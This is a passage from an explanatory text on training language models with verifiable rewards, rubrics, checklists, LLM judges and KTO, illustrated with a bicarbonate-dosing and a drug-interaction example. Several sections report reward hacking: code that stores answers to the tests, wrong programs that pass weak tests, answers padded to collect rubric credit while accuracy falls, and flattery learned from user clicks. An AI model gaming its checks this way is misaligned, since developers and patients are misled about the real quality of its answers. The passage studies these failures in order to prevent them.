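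Replacing the reward model with an answer key removes a major cause of over-optimisation, because the key stays equally accurate throughout training. Developers therefore have less need for a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), training on verifiable tasks without this penalty is now common, and the penalty has mattered most for tasks without a definite answer.

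Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the checks teach a model anything or only make it more confident in answers it was already likely to give. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by rewarding correct final answers, and another by rewarding the outputs that were most probable under the original model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first scored 66.9%. The second reached 63.5% at its best, then fell to 19.6% because very short outputs tend to be the most probable. On harder competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct answers was consistently better. Greater confidence may therefore explain much of the gain on easy problems, but not on hard ones.

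For tasks on which every attempt fails, Verma (2026) recommends training on demonstrations first and giving partial credit if the reward stays at 0. This advice comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on Verma's own training runs.

Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that adds rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics. It also cites an experiment in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

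### Wrong outputs that pass the tests

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that sorts a list, and three tests check it. A function that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers passes every test without sorting anything.

Weak tests do the most damage on tasks the model can rarely solve. Correct programs and wrong programs that pass the tests get the same reward, and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that training doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 2% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Once training has eliminated the failures, 83% of programs are correct and 17% have faults that the tests miss. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass, the same training produces programs that all pass the tests but are wrong 95% of the time.

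Adding other rewards to a check can give a model new ways to cheat. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several components, he advises making the reward depend on correctness first. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and measure how often programs that pass the training tests fail the tests they kept out.

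### How rubric training works

Most medical questions have no single correct wording, but a doctor can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Training on a rubric has four steps.

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The policy writes several answers to that prompt.
3. An LLM judge marks each answer as meeting or failing each criterion.
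4. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

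Suppose an answer calculates the 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it, without a warning. The table applies the weights the researchers used in training. A strict judge requires every part of a criterion, while a lenient one accepts half.

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | failed | failed |
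| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | failed | failed |
| Shows the sum, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | failed | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | met |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | failed | met |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | failed | failed |
| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.51 |

A bare answer of "about 150 mEq" meets the dose criterion and the last criterion, so it earns a reward of 0.36. The strict judge ranks it just above the dangerous answer, but the lenient judge ranks it well below the dangerous answer. Adding up marks lets the marks for showing working offset a dangerous error.

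### How much rubrics improved models

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, usually from a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on them and tested the medical version on HealthBench, a 2025 collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. HealthBench adds points for the criteria an answer meets, subtracts points for harmful or unwanted content, and divides the result by the maximum possible score. If an answer earns 12 of 20 possible points and loses 6, it scores 30%.

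In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. The model trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on an LLM judge's direct grades from 1 to 10. It also did 7% better on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The experiments didn't include a reward model trained on comparisons, so neither figure measures a gain over preference training.

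A second experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations not used in training, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct grade | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer to consult | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
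| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the improvement. Developers who already have good reference answers may therefore gain only a few points by turning them into rubrics.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with preference-trained reward models. The researchers generated checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 user requests by having a model list ways sample responses could fail. An LLM judge scored two responses to each request on every item, and a program also checked items such as whether a certain word appeared. The researchers then turned the weighted totals into preference pairs, kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct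 on them with DPO. For comparison, they used two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred responses.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
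| Arena-Hard (overall preference) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (overall preference) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The title overstates the results. Checklists did best when a request contained explicit requirements, but the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of overall preference, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklist scores were also much worse than either reward model at picking the safer of two responses, and the researchers say the method isn't a substitute for safety training.

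Checks and judges compensated for each other's mistakes. When a user asked for a Spanish translation, the program that tested for Spanish gave full marks to garbled text in several languages, while the judge gave it 0. But the judging took a lot of computing time, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

### Longer answers with more mistakes

A policy can exploit a rubric by fooling the judge or by meeting the criteria with a worse answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria.

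With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's marks levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. In medicine, the three panel models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges' most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, as the lenient judge does with the bicarbonate answer.

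Using a stronger judge in training didn't prevent the other kind of exploitation. When the panel compared answers from before and after this training using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original on 78.4%. The average length of the answers rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
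| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the criteria are the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer can include more of what the rubric lists, but it also has more chances to be wrong. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding errors or unwanted content, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. But this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also instructed the panel, when judging without a rubric, to count false claims and favour short, accurate answers over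 long lists with errors, so the panel was not a neutral substitute for readers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Without a rubric, two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. One answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

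One remedy is to add criteria about what to avoid, but these are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. Developers could instead write such criteria after reading the policy's answers. The checklist researchers did something similar. Their model had begun to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly, without excess material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which reduces what a policy gains from a fixed template but doesn't supply missing criteria.

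### When a threshold matters more than an order

Some qualities have a minimum that every output must reach. For example, a patient needs a safe answer, not just the safer of two dangerous ones.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a difficult question are acceptable. If a developer draws pairs at random, 64% of them contain two unacceptable answers, and raters still have to prefer one. Only the 32% of pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer can teach the model to tell the two apart, and the data doesn't show which pairs those are. Asking raters "Is this safe to send?" about each answer shows directly which answers are acceptable.

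Direct grades depend on how lenient each rater is, a problem that comparisons avoid. They work best when the standard for passing is written down, such as "names the maximum daily dose". A question like "Is this harmful?" leaves far more to the rater's judgment.

Developers can use good/bad labels to train a classifier that blocks bad outputs, or to train the policy itself. The best-known method for the policy is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and others published in 2024. It borrows from the psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, it treats β × log(policy probability / reference probability) as an output's reward. Call this h, and let σ be the logistic function. The loss is

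1 − σ(h − z) for a good output, and 1 − σ(z − h) for a bad one

where z is β times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Reducing the loss pushes good outputs above z and bad ones below it.

An output at z has the largest effect on training, and one 4 units away has about a fourteenth of that effect. Outputs that the policy already treats correctly therefore have little effect, and so do those it gets badly wrong. Reducing the effect of the badly wrong ones is useful if the label was a mistake, but harmful if the example was merely difficult.

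KTO can train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that chatbots already collect, because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. Developers can give the rarer label more weight if, for example, nine in ten clicks are positive. But KTO trains the model to give whatever answers users approve of, including flattering ones.

### Learning single scores from comparisons

Absolute grades are expensive to collect, but comparisons already exist in large numbers. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to train a language model as a judge that scores one answer at a time. The judge follows a rubric that combines general criteria with criteria specific to the prompt. It scores the preferred and rejected answers separately, several times each.

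Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 7, 8 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6, 5 and 7. The rejected answer averages 6, so training reinforces the judgements that gave the preferred answer 7 and 8, but not the one that gave it 5. Likewise, the preferred answer averages about 6.7, so training reinforces the judgements that gave the rejected answer 6 and 5, but not the one that gave it 7. This requires knowing which answer was preferred, but not the correct score for either.

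Jian and colleagues compared their judge with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs. At 8 billion parameters, the judge was slightly worse on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better response (84.3% against 86.3%), but better on RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences of style (78.7% against 70.3%). When each model chose the best of eight responses from a weak model, the judge's choices won 20.0% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the Bradley–Terry model's won 14.7%. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, the two were practically equal.

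Like Bradley–Terry scores, these scores have no built-in pass mark, because training depends only on the differences between them. To decide that 6 is a pass, a developer needs some answers with absolute labels, much as the painting experts needed a few agreed works to anchor their scale.

### What LLM judges change

All of these rubric experiments used language models in place of human raters. This is hard to avoid because training requires so many judgments. If a policy generates 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, and each question has seven or eight criteria, one pass through the data requires about 2.4 million judgments.

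A good judge model can be about as reliable as a person on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of a panel of models with those of medical and science experts. The panel members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, within the range reported for agreement between human experts. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate at choosing between a good medical answer and a deliberately damaged one, with the largest gains for small models.

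However, a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts had an F1 score of 76.3, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. Although the scores were close, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many credits that the whole panel rejected across the training runs. Training reinforces responses that a judge wrongly passes, so developers should measure false passes separately from false failures.

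Using the same judge to train and test a model hides these errors. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both, so part of their gain on HealthBench may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates. The improvement on GPQA Diamond is more reliable evidence, because that test has an answer key.

When an LLM judges answers, people still have to write the criteria, settle conflicts between them and check samples of the judge's work. If half of a site's users want short answers and half want long ones, a judge that always picks the long ones gives consistent labels but ignores half the users. If the judge has no information about an interaction between two drugs, collecting more of its verdicts won't reveal the interaction.

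### One medical answer, four signals

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Ibuprofen can make lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, less effective, and the combination can harm the kidneys, especially in people who are dehydrated or take diuretics. A good answer is correct, cites its sources, gives the necessary warnings and doesn't frighten the patient. A rater who had to judge all of these qualities with a single choice between two answers might pick the more reassuring one.

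| Quality | Signal | Who or what supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Verifiable reward | A pharmacist's answer key |
| Citation support | A check of each quotation and a pass/fail grade for each claim | A program and an LLM judge |
| Required warnings | A short rubric, with every item compulsory | A clinician writes it and an LLM judge applies it |
| Tone | Pairwise comparison | Patients |

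The model can end each answer with "no known problem", "ask a pharmacist first" or "do not combine", so that a program can check this verdict against the answer key. The explanation may still contain false statements, so the citation grade has to cover every medical claim in it. This also discourages padding, because each extra claim needs its own support.

A program can confirm that a cited quotation appears word for word in the source. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim takes judgement. Clinicians should check a sample of the judge's decisions and choose which sources the model may cite.

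The first three qualities should act as gates. An answer that fails any of them gets 0, and one that passes all of them gets 1, plus up to 0.2 for tone. This prevents a kind answer without the kidney warning from beating a blunt one that includes it, which could happen if the marks were simply added up. If nearly every answer fails at first, the developer can give partial credit for each gate passed, as long as the total stays below 1.

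A rubric should have few compulsory items. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of the items an answer satisfies, a perfect answer has a 9% chance of failing at least one of three items and a 22% chance of failing at least one of eight items. Useful but inessential details can earn a small bonus instead.

Patients compare only answers that have passed the gates, so they can focus on tone without judging the pharmacology. They may still prefer answers that play down the warning, and a model trained on their choices could learn to mention kidney damage in the mildest words the judge accepts. Clinicians therefore need to compare some of the highest-scoring answers with answers the model gave before training, without using the rubric, and say which they would give to a patient.
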